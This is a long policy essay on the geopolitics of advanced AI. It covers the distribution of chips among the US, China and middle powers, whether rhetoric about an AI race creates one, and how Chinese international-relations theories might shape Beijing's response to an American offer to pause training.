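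Computing power is distributed more unevenly, closer to a world with a single dominant power. The ownership figure for China leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates made up roughly a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. But domestic production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects China's Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

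An author who counts China as an AI power is therefore judging by its models more than its chips, which makes it harder to dismiss other countries for having too few chips. If China could almost match the best American model with about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, a coalition with a similar share might do the same. On the 2031 projection, Europe and the other countries would together have about 16%, slightly more than China, but they lack a common government or company to direct those chips toward one purpose. Dror Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's data, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train the frontier models in its database.

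### Power without frontier models

Third countries matter most in the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks three scarce inputs: advanced wafers, the packaging that joins chips to memory, and the memory itself. Taiwan's TSMC makes the wafers and does the packaging, while South Korean companies make most of the memory. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply much of the other equipment and many of the chemicals. Because new factories take years to build, these suppliers gained leverage in 2026, when, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), chip production became a binding limit on how fast AI companies could add computing power.

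Waltz argued that superpowers could restrain their allies because they did not need them. In 1914, Germany needed Austria-Hungary, its only ally in Europe, and so promised to support it in a quarrel with Serbia that became a world war. The United States now relies on Taiwan for nearly all its leading AI chips and would find it hard to stand aside from a conflict there. This dependence weakens Waltz's argument as applied to AI, though it may lessen in time, since TSMC began making chips in an expanded American operation in 2025.

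Taiwan's position also affects Beijing's choices. Lawfare suggests that the "silicon shield", the protection many people have thought Taiwan gets from China's need for its chips, may be weakening as American export controls cut China off from the best chips anyway. A forum post, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, predicts that a war would cut everyone off from Taiwanese chips but disrupt China's own factories less. Epoch AI, however, estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the supply of semiconductors. Both could be right, because Epoch AI's figure covers all semiconductors. A war might narrow the American lead in AI and still damage the Chinese economy more than the American one.

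The Gulf states supply money and plan to host large data centres. They seem to influence the pace of AI more than its direction. When war in Iran threatened shipping through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment but probably would not derail the expansion.

The European Union has influence through its market. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes the EU's AI Act as the first legally binding international regulation of AI. Foreign developers must comply with it to sell in Europe. This gives the EU some say over the models that American and Chinese developers offer to the public, but much less over a secret military project.

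Some companies have more AI computing power than most countries. Google owns about a quarter of the world's total, nearly five times as much as all Chinese companies together, according to Epoch AI. Companies also make choices that look like foreign policy. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its models to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. But no company can defend itself against an army, so none is a great power in Wayman's sense. Natorski finds that companies take part in international talks on AI, but governments keep the final say over what to negotiate and sign. A scenario writer should usually treat Google as a player within American politics, as in the accounts of OpenBrain, rather than as a third pole.

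### Yan's two powers and Wang's many

Two leading Chinese scholars of international relations disagree about how to describe this world. Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University calls it bipolar but not a new cold war. In *Avoiding War, but Always Worried*, Yan (2021) defines a cold war as a contest to spread an ideology through proxy wars, and thinks neither Washington nor Beijing is fighting one. Nuclear weapons deter a direct attack. Conquest has also lost much of its appeal, because wealth now comes from digital innovation, and data, unlike land and oil, accumulates with use instead of running short. Yan therefore expected an "uneasy peace" in which cyberattacks continue and each country fears the other, but war is unlikely.

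Wang Jisi of Peking University rejects the word bipolar. In a December 2025 conversation reported in The Star's *Beyond bipolar*, he described "two superpowers and many strong powers". The United States still has its alliances, though they are weaker, and China has few allies, so there are no rival blocs like those of the Cold War. Most countries want good relations with both. Wang also dismissed Donald Trump's talk of a "G2", in which the two countries would manage world affairs together, because he could not think of any other country that would accept it.

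Wayman's distinction settles much of this dispute. Yan counts powerful states, while Wang also looks for camps, so the world they describe could be bipolar in power but not in alliances. In a 2020 discussion summarised in the Belfer Center's *U.S.-China Bipolar Rivalry in the Digital Age*, Yan also predicted that most other countries would hedge between Washington and Beijing and choose their partners selectively.

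They differ more over the danger. Wang put the chance of a military conflict between the United States and China within ten years at 30%, although his world has the combination of strong powers and loose alignments that Wayman's results suggest is safer. One reason, which a count of powers cannot capture, is that he thinks disagreements about intentions are very hard to resolve and that closer contact does not always help.

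AI has also weakened one of Yan's premises. Data may grow with use, but advanced chips are scarce, and a chip that goes to an American data centre cannot go to a Chinese one. These chips are now the most valuable input to the digital economy, and they come mainly from Taiwan, whose status is disputed. This does not affect Yan's argument from nuclear deterrence, but it makes his claim that economic competition will not lead to war harder to defend.

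### Futures that need a third player

**A coalition of middle powers.** *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement that would forbid superintelligence and whose members would try to deter everyone else from building it. In January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together for a less drastic aim. He said that Canada was working with other democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). According to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), more governments are also pursuing "sovereign AI", meaning AI capacity of their own.

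These plans need different members. A coalition would need money, electricity and chips to build a competitive model, so the Gulf states would be useful. A coalition trying to stop the superpowers would need Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which the chip supply depends on. Without them, it could protest against a race but would have few means of slowing it.

**A supplier's veto.** One of those four countries might be able to halt chip deliveries alone. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, if deliveries had stopped a year ago, the world would have about 30% of the computing power it has now. A veto could slow a race but not disarm anyone, because existing chips would keep working.

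Using the veto would put Taiwan's trade and security at risk. AI-related goods make up 74% of its exports, according to Allianz Trade figures reported in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*, and it depends on American protection. In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan used their position to join American restrictions on selling chip equipment to China. A veto against both superpowers would be unprecedented. A supplier might more plausibly refuse to cooperate with a treaty that ignored its interests, for instance if Taipei feared that Washington had traded away Taiwan's security for Chinese inspections. That refusal would be enough to damage the plan in *AI 2040*, which relies on auditors in chip factories.

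**Rival blocs with separate rules.** Countries might instead divide into two groups, each with its own chips, models and safety standards. China's new AI cooperation organisation and the Paris Call could be early steps towards this, or could overlap harmlessly. This future looks the same as managed rivalry unless the scenario includes more than two powers, because the difference is that no country is left in the middle to host talks or supply inspectors whom both sides trust. Wang thinks most countries are trying to avoid this future.

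### When two are enough

A scenario can leave out third countries if it is short and the two powers use only what they already have. A week-long crisis over a sabotaged data centre, for example, would end before either side ran out of chips. A scenario can also treat a country as part of a larger power if the country would follow that power in every branch of the story. The Netherlands and Japan followed the United States in restricting exports to China in 2023, so this is a fair assumption about those controls, but it may not hold if Washington also asks the two countries to stop supplying American companies.

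Leaving out other countries changes the result when a deal has to last. In a scenario with only two countries, a joint pause would hold for as long as both kept their word, but Scher and colleagues expected such a pause to last only a couple of years without enforcement elsewhere.

Smuggling through third countries can also undermine inspections. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Inspectors who visited only the declared data centres in the United States and China could have missed all of these chips.

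## Does talk of a race create one?

Scenarios with two powers or many usually begin with governments that already see each other as rivals in AI. Constructivists want to know how they came to see each other that way. Some critics of American AI policy think politicians and companies may be starting a race with China by talking about one so much.

### How rivals could talk themselves into a race

The strong constructivist claim is that two states may race mainly because they have come to describe themselves as racing. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton named this kind of belief a self-fulfilling prophecy. If people believe that a sound bank is failing, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Wendt applies the term to realism, arguing that governments that expect the worst of each other set off a security dilemma, and the world comes to look the way realists describe it.

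In Wendt's example of two states that have never met, one makes a gesture, such as laying down its arms or advancing. The other has to guess what the gesture means and responds, and the first must then interpret that response. After many such exchanges, each has a settled view of the other as an enemy or a friend. Realists would advise both to assume the worst from the start, because a mistake could be fatal. Wendt replies that no society could function if people acted on the worst possibility instead of the likely ones. If aliens arrived in a single ship and seemed to come in peace, it would be foolish to attack them and make an enemy.

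Speech matters more in the theory of securitisation than in Wendt's account, where most gestures are deeds. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Securitisation happens when someone presents an issue as a threat to survival and an audience accepts this as grounds for measures it would normally reject. If the audience is not persuaded, the speaker has only made a "securitising move". For example, a company might warn that China will dominate the world if it gets ahead in AI, and legislators who believe this might drop safety rules or fund a crash programme, which would give Beijing a real programme to respond to.

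Neither theory implies that a country can end a race by refusing to talk about one. Wendt accepts that a single aggressive state can force the others to compete, especially if it appears before they have learned to trust one another.

### How the race story spread in Washington

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, and three co-authors traced the American story of an AI race in a 2026 paper, *When the Chips Are Down*. One of them retells much of it in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The evidence is what companies and officials said in public, including testimony to Congress, advertisements, essays, policy filings and government plans.

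Talk of an AI race with China became common in 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, cited China's progress when it called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI. In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the American government's AI plan, and used it to argue for more data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules.

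Critics of this story often claim all at once that it is false, that it serves the people who tell it, and that it causes racing. Each claim needs different evidence, and any one could be true without the others.

### Is the story false?

The answer depends on what kind of race people mean. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the companies racing towards AGI are mostly American and racing each other. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that Beijing had not made AGI a national priority and cared more about using AI to modernise the economy. Transformer adds that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to take central control of the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. This is good evidence against an open Chinese sprint to AGI, but it cannot rule out a secret one.

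Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) tests the phrase "arms race" against the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which rival states increase military spending by more than 10% a year, compared with a normal 4% or 5%. Scharre found that American military research on AI came to about $5 billion in 2020, or 0.7% of the defence budget, far too little to qualify. Wallace's definition concerns total military spending and requires both rivals to speed up. A test of AI spending alone might give a different result, because the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or roughly 31% a year, according to Transformer.

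Others object that AI, unlike a race, has no finish line, as *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs also argues. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, add that knowledge about AI leaks so quickly that a leader's progress helps its rivals advance too. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. Rivals then knew that the approach could succeed, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson, who are law professors, admit that a lead might last if AI could keep improving itself, but they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow this down. If they are wrong about those shortages, the race may have a finish line.

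The critics have shown that a popular description of the rivalry between the two countries is wrong in important ways, but not that the countries aren't rivals. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, rejects the word "race" but still describes a contest for power over the chokepoints in the chip supply. Scharre likewise thinks "security dilemma" describes military competition in AI better than "arms race" does.

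### Whom does it serve?

The evidence that talk of a race serves companies' interests is much stronger, because companies have openly used it to ask for what they wanted. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds the same national security language in other major AI companies' responses to the government's request for advice. In 2017, according to Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

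Rendall and colleagues compare the technology companies to earlier groups that knew more than the public about a foreign threat and gained from exaggerating it. However, people can also profit from a true warning, and the companies do not all want the same policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip sales to China, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world.

Critics of the story also have connections. Transformer's editor is one of the paper's co-authors. Its main funder also paid for research at two think tanks that, by Transformer's account, helped shape the Biden administration's thinking on China, so in this case it is hard to infer the conclusion from the funding.

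### Does it cause racing?

To show that talk causes racing, critics would need evidence that governments or companies acted differently because of it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) comes closest to showing that talk persuaded an audience. It analyses the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 and finds that industry witnesses linked unrestricted development to American values and that several senators then took up the idea, though those senators might already have believed it.

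Talk of a race has also failed to persuade. Advertisements for a pause on state AI laws warned against letting China get ahead, yet the Senate rejected the pause almost unanimously. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests, said it would let China take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models.

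The best evidence that belief in a race affected policy comes from the Biden administration. Axios reported that officials privately said they calculated every move to keep China from winning. They weren't speaking publicly, so they probably meant it. The administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, before the idea that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance became popular among its advisers. Belief in a race may also have led to large construction projects. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure that its backers justified partly by the need to stay competitive. But the companies also compete with one another, so they might have built much of it anyway.

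There is far less evidence from China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published a plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told her group that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one remark, reported secondhand, but it describes the effect the theory predicts.

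The claim that the race story is false is also in tension with the claim that it causes racing. Americans have talked about an AI race since 2017. If China is still not racing to AGI, nine years of such talk have not been enough to make it start. Rendall and colleagues avoid the contradiction by placing the danger in the future, when Beijing may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

Race talk has not ruled out diplomacy either. In September 2026, the New York Times quoted President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" That same month, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

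### Words or power

Realists would reply that Americans began to talk about a race because China was growing stronger and had announced its ambitions. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, gave an early warning about the dangers of this language, but they also accepted that it reflected "real shifts in strategy", including China's. Realists can also explain escalation without referring to talk. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which American technology controls and Chinese responses to them provoke further measures. Wendt could accept that description too, since a chip ban would count as a gesture in his theory. The description is evidence only against the narrower claim that talk itself creates the race.

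Distinguishing these explanations requires a case in which beliefs changed but the balance of power did not. American chip policy is an imperfect example. Biden's officials restricted chip sales partly because they feared that China would reach AGI first. Trump's advisers were more doubtful about AGI, and one, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea that it was imminent a distraction. The new administration allowed more sales to spread American technology. The balance of power had changed much less than the policy, which suggests that beliefs about AI mattered. But both administrations said they were in a race, so that description alone did little to determine policy. Interests also changed. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the new policy partly to technology companies that could no longer increase their profits under the controls.

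A better test would come if an American government stopped talking about a race while Chinese AI kept improving. Realists would expect Washington to keep its controls and military programmes, and Beijing to stay on guard. Constructivists would expect both to relax over several years, even though neither had become weaker. Chinese records showing that officials justified a crash programme by quoting American speeches would also support the critics. If the officials instead cited chip controls or the abilities of American models, American policy and capabilities would seem to matter more than talk.

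The source of the hostility also affects what could end it. Wendt thinks reassurance can change a state that learned aggression from how others treated it, but not one whose aggression comes purely from domestic politics. If the critics are right that lobbying sustains talk of a race, Chinese reassurances may do little, and Americans would have to change that talk themselves. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) includes an essay in which the historian Lawrence Freedman finds domestic pressure behind earlier races as well.

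### Aims as variables in a scenario

A scenario author who takes constructivism seriously cannot treat rivalry between governments as fixed. Each government's view of the other becomes a variable, separate from whether they have signed an agreement.

| | No treaty | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **Each sees the other as an enemy** | A race, or a standoff that rests on threats | Inspections, with both sides looking for ways to cheat |
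| **Neither sees the other as an enemy** | Restraint through shared norms | Rules that mostly confirm what both already want |

A single coordination axis tends to run from the top left cell of this table to the bottom right, so it can miss the other two. RAND's Corked Bottle scenario, in which both powers evade their treaty, belongs in the top right.

Leaders can also change course without changing how they see each other. *Against racing to AGI* considers cooperation realistic if the leading countries come to understand the dangers of a race. Two enemies could understand those dangers and remain enemies, and they would probably start racing again if the technology came to seem safe. The restraint might last longer if they had stopped seeing each other as threats.

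### Norms without a treaty

The bottom-left cell depends on norms, or shared expectations about how states should behave. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a "nuclear taboo" developed after 1945. American officials seriously discussed using nuclear weapons in Korea in 1953 but hardly considered using them against Iraq in 1991, although Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Scholars still disagree about how much of this restraint came from the taboo rather than ordinary caution.

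A similar norm may be forming against letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed, without a treaty, that humans should control any such decision. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect this limit, because automated launch might appeal to a weaker state that was falling behind. The Soviet Union built a partly automated launch system, known as the "dead hand", for a similar reason.

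Scharre recommends codes of conduct and joint declarations for military AI, and wants governments to tell each other how they test their systems. He thinks spending money on testing would persuade a rival more than promises would. He also advises officials not to claim there is an arms race, in case other countries respond by cutting corners. His own example suggests that avoiding the phrase would not be enough. The developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, were trying to meet a funding deadline, not beat a rival, when they ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

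Norms probably work best where everyone can see a violation. The whole world would know if a country used a nuclear weapon, but a country could train a forbidden AI model in secret. An author who relies on a norm against superintelligence therefore has to explain how anyone would notice a violation.

### Scenarios that change events

A published scenario is part of the talk about a race. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* predicted a contest with China and called for a vast expansion of computing power. Aschenbrenner then started an investment fund. According to Transformer, it has grown to more than $1.5 billion and mainly backs energy, chip and data centre companies. Investors who found his forecast convincing could help pay for the expansion it described.

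Readers can also take the rivalry in a scenario as a fact and ignore the warning attached to it. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, racing leads to disaster. Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it, but when the interviewer asked about pausing AI, he worried that China would not pause and that Americans would end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He may well have believed this before he read the scenario. An author who wants to prevent a race could reduce the risk of such a reading by saying that China's decision to race is an assumption, and by including a future in which China decides not to race.

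## Chinese theories of world order and Chinese AI strategy

Whether China decides to race for superintelligence depends partly on how its leaders think world politics works, but scenario writers mostly predict Chinese behaviour with theories from American and European universities. Some Chinese scholars want alternatives. In 1987, officials and academics at a seminar in Shanghai called for a national effort to build China's own theory of international relations. *Reconceptualizing International Order* (Xiong, Peterson and Braumoeller, 2024) reviews four influential theories that came out of this effort.

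### Four theories of order

Yan Xuetong, who describes the present world as bipolar, calls his theory moral realism. Like Western realists, he starts from states that resort to force because no authority stops them. His remedy is a dominant state with "humane authority" (*wangdao*), which must follow the rules itself before it can reward states that follow them and punish those that don't. Behaving well also serves that state's own interests, because a power competing for leadership wins more support at home and abroad if others respect its conduct. Yan's theory resembles Gilpin's version of hegemonic stability theory, in which the dominant state makes rules mainly for its own benefit, but Yan requires that state to obey them too. On this view, an American lead in AI would bring order only if Washington accepted the limits it wanted for everyone else.

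Qin Yaqing's relational theory is closest to constructivism, and Qin translated one of Wendt's books into Chinese. Wendt imagines two states that have never met and assumes that each is already a separate body that wants to survive. Qin thinks instead that a state's interests and identity depend on its relationships, so nobody can work out what it wants by looking at it alone. He argues that Western thinkers influenced by Hegel expect opposites to clash until one absorbs the other, while Daoists see opposites such as yin and yang as parts of one whole. In his theory, governments value a relationship for its own sake and learn to trust each other from how they behave, rather than by calculating whether the other side would gain by cheating. Qin wants this approach to complement rules, not replace them. His examples are ASEAN and APEC, regional groups that build trust through regular dealings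 even when they produce few results.

The philosopher Zhao Tingyang proposes a system called tianxia, or "all under heaven", in which the world is one political unit with no outsiders. He told Hanafi (2024), in *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy*, that its members would put reducing hostility ahead of pursuing their own interests and would judge changes by "Confucian improvement", under which nobody improves unless everybody does. An AI agreement worth 10 to one country and 14 to another would pass this test, though a realist in the first country might refuse it because the other country gains more. A deal worth 14 to one country and nothing to the other would fail, though many economists would call it an improvement because nobody loses.

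Zhao's theory partly resembles Kant's plan for perpetual peace, but Zhao wants institutions above the states, perhaps even a world state, rather than Kant's federation of independent states. He takes his model from the Zhou dynasty, about 3,000 years ago, which he believes benefited its members so much that outsiders wanted to join.

Ren Xiao and colleagues in Shanghai take the idea of symbiosis from nature, where different species can live together and benefit. They argue that Western governments treat similarity as the basis of cooperation and create conflict by pressing others to become democracies. Ren thinks countries can cooperate because they differ, much as an orchestra needs different instruments. Like liberals, he expects states to care more about what they gain than about who gains most. He rejects the liberal claim that democracies make better partners, but Keohane's institutionalism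 does not depend on that claim, so the two theories would often lead to the same conclusions about AI.

The four theories conflict most clearly over sovereignty. Ren's theory implies that states should stay out of one another's domestic politics, while Zhao wants global institutions strong enough to bind even the great powers. A scenario author therefore cannot treat "the Chinese view" as a single theory.

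### Vague mechanisms and useful theories

Xiong and colleagues criticise the theories for being vague about how the orders they describe would come about. Yan assumes that states already share some moral principles, but the theorists do not settle who would decide what counts as just, or how to stop powerful states from deciding it in their own favour. Zhao accepts that his system can look utopian. The theorists also present ancient Chinese empires as moral and effective, and play down the force that held them together. Their historical examples do not show that anyone has built a hierarchy without exploitation, attractive as the idea is.

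Critics also suspect some of these scholars of serving the state. The best evidence concerns Ren, who wrote *A Chinese Theory of International Relations, on China's Own Terms* (2025) for the Communist Party's main theoretical journal. In it, he urges scholars to turn Xi Jinping's ideas about diplomacy into academic concepts. He also shares the official view that other kinds of government can be as reliable as democracies.

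The charge fits Zhao less well. The world institutions he proposes would weaken the sovereignty that Beijing defends, and he told Hanafi he was not sure that China could count as a model of tianxia. Yan objects to having a national school at all and wants theories that apply everywhere. Xiong and colleagues infer that Yan's idea of humane authority could mean that China takes over the American role, which would probably bring conflict. But in Synapse's *China has no intention to replace US as a global leader* (2026), Yan describes Beijing's stated position as responding to what America abandons.

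A theory can be right even if it serves a government, and Mearsheimer also thinks states should follow the logic of his theory. But if Chinese scholars adapt their theories to official policy, those theories are weak independent evidence of what Beijing will do, because they may justify decisions leaders have already made. Xiong and colleagues report that scholars advise officials through consultations and internal reports, and that officials tell scholars what they need.

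### Zhao, Di and Xiao on AI

Zhao has applied tianxia to AI himself. Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* summarises an essay in which Zhao, like the philosopher Nick Bostrom in his 2014 book, treats superintelligence as a threat to human existence. Zhao's conditions for safety include energy so plentiful that people and machines do not compete for it, and a built-in device that destroys an AI system if it tries to change its own programming. He also wants a tianxia system to govern the technology. According to Zhou's *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, Zhao argues in his 2022 book that the danger comes from machines that could reflect on themselves and rewrite their own rules, and that only a tianxia system can manage such risks.

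MIRI's draft treaty would also impose worldwide limits, but it relies on a coalition of states to enforce them. Zhao's global authority lies beyond a binding treaty on the coordination axis, and none of the scenario sets from 2024 to 2026 extends that far. Governments would have to create the authority before anyone built superintelligence, and Zhao does not explain how they could do so in time. In a comment published by Fudan University (2026), he wrote that all strategies for responding to superintelligence have shortcomings and may prove ineffective, and he did not exempt his own.

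Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University who often meets officials from Chinese ministries, doubts that superintelligence will ever arrive. His *China's AI Strategy*, a translated essay from September 2025, compares American companies to Daoists seeking immortality, and Chinese AI to a craftsman who improves by working in mines, ports and hospitals. He wants Beijing to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, even at a loss. More than six billion people live outside China and the United States, and Di thinks whichever country gets their data and money will improve its AI faster. Chinese companies help spread Chinese AI by giving their models away. Di likens this to Mao's strategy of winning the countryside before attacking the cities.

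Di uses Chinese imagery, but his argument is similar to Jeffrey Ding's claim that national power depends on spreading a technology widely. Di's argument is also highly competitive, since he treats other countries as territory to win and expects China to go on the offensive in chips within five years. If China followed his advice, it would neither race for AGI nor cooperate. The advice also depends on his forecast. Di cited companies that found AI made programming less efficient, a finding that already looks dated. A country that had concentrated on cheap exports might also be badly placed if a rival did build superintelligence.

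Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), reasons from an American source. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, takes Herz's account of the security dilemma and applies it point by point:

- No binding treaty or global authority governs AI, which corresponds to anarchy.
- China's industrial plans alarmed Washington, and American chip controls then convinced Beijing that Washington wanted to contain it.
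- Governments have responded by putting security ahead of trade and cooperation.
- American technology restrictions and exclusive alliances have not made anyone safer.

Xiao's remedies would also be familiar to a Western reader. Each government would tell the other which areas of AI are too sensitive for cooperation and stop expanding those areas. The two would keep official channels open in a crisis and work together on safety.

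Xiao's article counts against the idea that Chinese strategists reason from a separate tradition, since it contains no Confucian or Daoist premise and uses a concept that Americans teach to students. But it is only one article, and Xiao wrote it in reply to an American author. CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI since 2019, so participants have had time to learn a common vocabulary.

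Articles for Chinese readers are a better test. In *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism"), published in Chinese in a Peking University journal, Qi (2025) argues from the theory of risk. Qi classifies dealings between countries over AI by how large the risks are and how easily people can recognise them. This produces four types, from joint development to racing and confrontation, and two countries can be in several at once. They might cooperate on green industry while racing to build language models. Qi's objection to a simple choice between competition and cooperation applies equally to a single coordination axis and does not depend on any of the four Chinese theories.

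Chinese publications also contain familiar disagreements. An article in China-US Focus argues that the military rivalry over AI is not simply a security dilemma, because neither country merely wants to preserve the status quo, a view closer to Mearsheimer's than to Herz's. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, argues that countries and companies promote the accounts of AI risk that suit their interests. Critics of talk of an AI race say much the same about American companies.

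These writers show that Chinese experts can use the same theories as Western experts, but not which theories persuade Xi Jinping. The security dilemma may also appeal to Chinese authors because it lets them explain the rivalry without calling China an aggressor.

### Is China pursuing AGI?

CNAS considered four ways of interpreting what is happening in China and concluded that Chinese policy is a "messy" mixture of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide Chinese AI work the way it guides Silicon Valley's, and it may never do so.

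Other analysts take firmer positions. In the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) traces official interest in AGI to a 2018 Politburo meeting and finds local AGI programmes from 2020 onwards. Johnson also cites the "AI+" plan of August 2025, in which the State Council, China's cabinet, set goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers do not aim at AGI and want AI as a powerful technology for general use.

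The AI+ plan supports Chan's view more than Johnson's. Its main numerical targets are for AI use, with smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Official mentions of AGI are also ambiguous, because the Chinese term can simply mean general-purpose AI. The newsletter High Capacity found that the city of Beijing's measures to promote AGI hardly differed from ordinary support for AI.

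Johnson can answer that Chinese officials expect advanced research and wide adoption to help each other. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes developers in the city exposing AI to practical problems as a route to general AI. If this works, Di's craftsman could become the superintelligence that Di doubts, and Sullivan and Feldman's choice between a China that races and one that does not would leave out a China that pursues both advanced research and wide adoption.

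Part of the disagreement comes from treating China as one actor. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, talks openly about building AGI. The industry ministry wants better factories, and cities want investment. Security analysts watch American breakthroughs. After Anthropic disclosed its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) warned that such advances might intensify geopolitical competition. Li works at a think tank with ties to China's Ministry of State Security. These actors do not form organised factions like the hawks and doves of *AI 2027*, and outsiders seldom see how they argue. But another American breakthrough could strengthen those who want to race at the expense of those who agree with Di.

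The Chinese foreign ministry documents that MIRI lists include the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and an action plan from July 2025. The 2023 text calls for human control of AI and respect for national sovereignty, and opposes exclusive blocs. These positions are much closer to Ren's theory than to Zhao's world government. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) see the same diplomacy as a bid for influence. Both readings can be right under Yan's theory, in which a rising power gains influence by appearing to behave better than its rival.

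### How Beijing might answer an American offer

Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead in AI and proposes that both countries stop larger training runs for two years and admit inspectors. The table applies three theories to four versions of this offer. The realist reading uses Mearsheimer's and Grieco's argument that states worry about relative gains. The predictions are inferences from each theory, since neither Yan nor Qin has published a prediction for this case.

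| Version of the offer | Realism | Yan's moral realism | Qin's relational theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limits preserve the American lead | Refuse if China is catching up; accept if the gap would otherwise grow | Make the same calculation, but publish a rival offer to win over other countries | Avoid a yes or no and propose regular talks |
| The limits are the same, but the United States has already stopped for three months | Use the three months to catch up, then decide as before | Match the pause, because refusing would give Washington the moral lead | Answer with a similar gesture |
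| The limits are the same, but Washington expelled Chinese diplomats a week earlier | Decide as before | Refuse and blame American conduct | Postpone talks until relations improve |
| The limits let China draw level, and inspections are strict | Accept | Accept | Accept, but ask for inspections to begin gradually |

All three theories predict agreement in the last row, so a signed treaty on those terms would not show which one was right. The first row is not much more useful, because a realist government that was catching up might also propose long talks to gain time.

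The predictions differ most in the middle rows, where only American conduct changes and the limits and the American lead stay the same. For a realist like Mearsheimer, conduct should have little effect on China's response, because a rival's good conduct is weak evidence of its future intentions. Yan and Qin both expect conduct to matter, for different reasons. Yan expects China to respond because other countries are watching, so an American pause kept secret from those countries would achieve little. Qin expects China to respond even if no other country knows about the pause.

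Western constructivists would agree with Qin about much of this, since Wendt also thinks states learn from each other's gestures. The clearest difference is that Qin expects governments to keep a relationship going even when it produces nothing. An author who already uses realism and constructivism would therefore gain less from adding Qin's theory than from adding Yan's, which makes the opinion of third countries part of the bargaining.

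The record so far does not settle the matter. Xi and Biden made their November 2024 promise about human control of nuclear weapons while American chip controls were in force. Under Qin's theory, such hostile treatment should have made agreement harder, but realists can reply that the promise required neither country to give anything up. Official talks on AI had already lapsed by then. The two governments last held them in May 2024 and agreed to resume them only in May 2026 (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). A government that valued the relationship for its own sake would have tried to keep talking, though Washington may have chosen to let the talks lapse.

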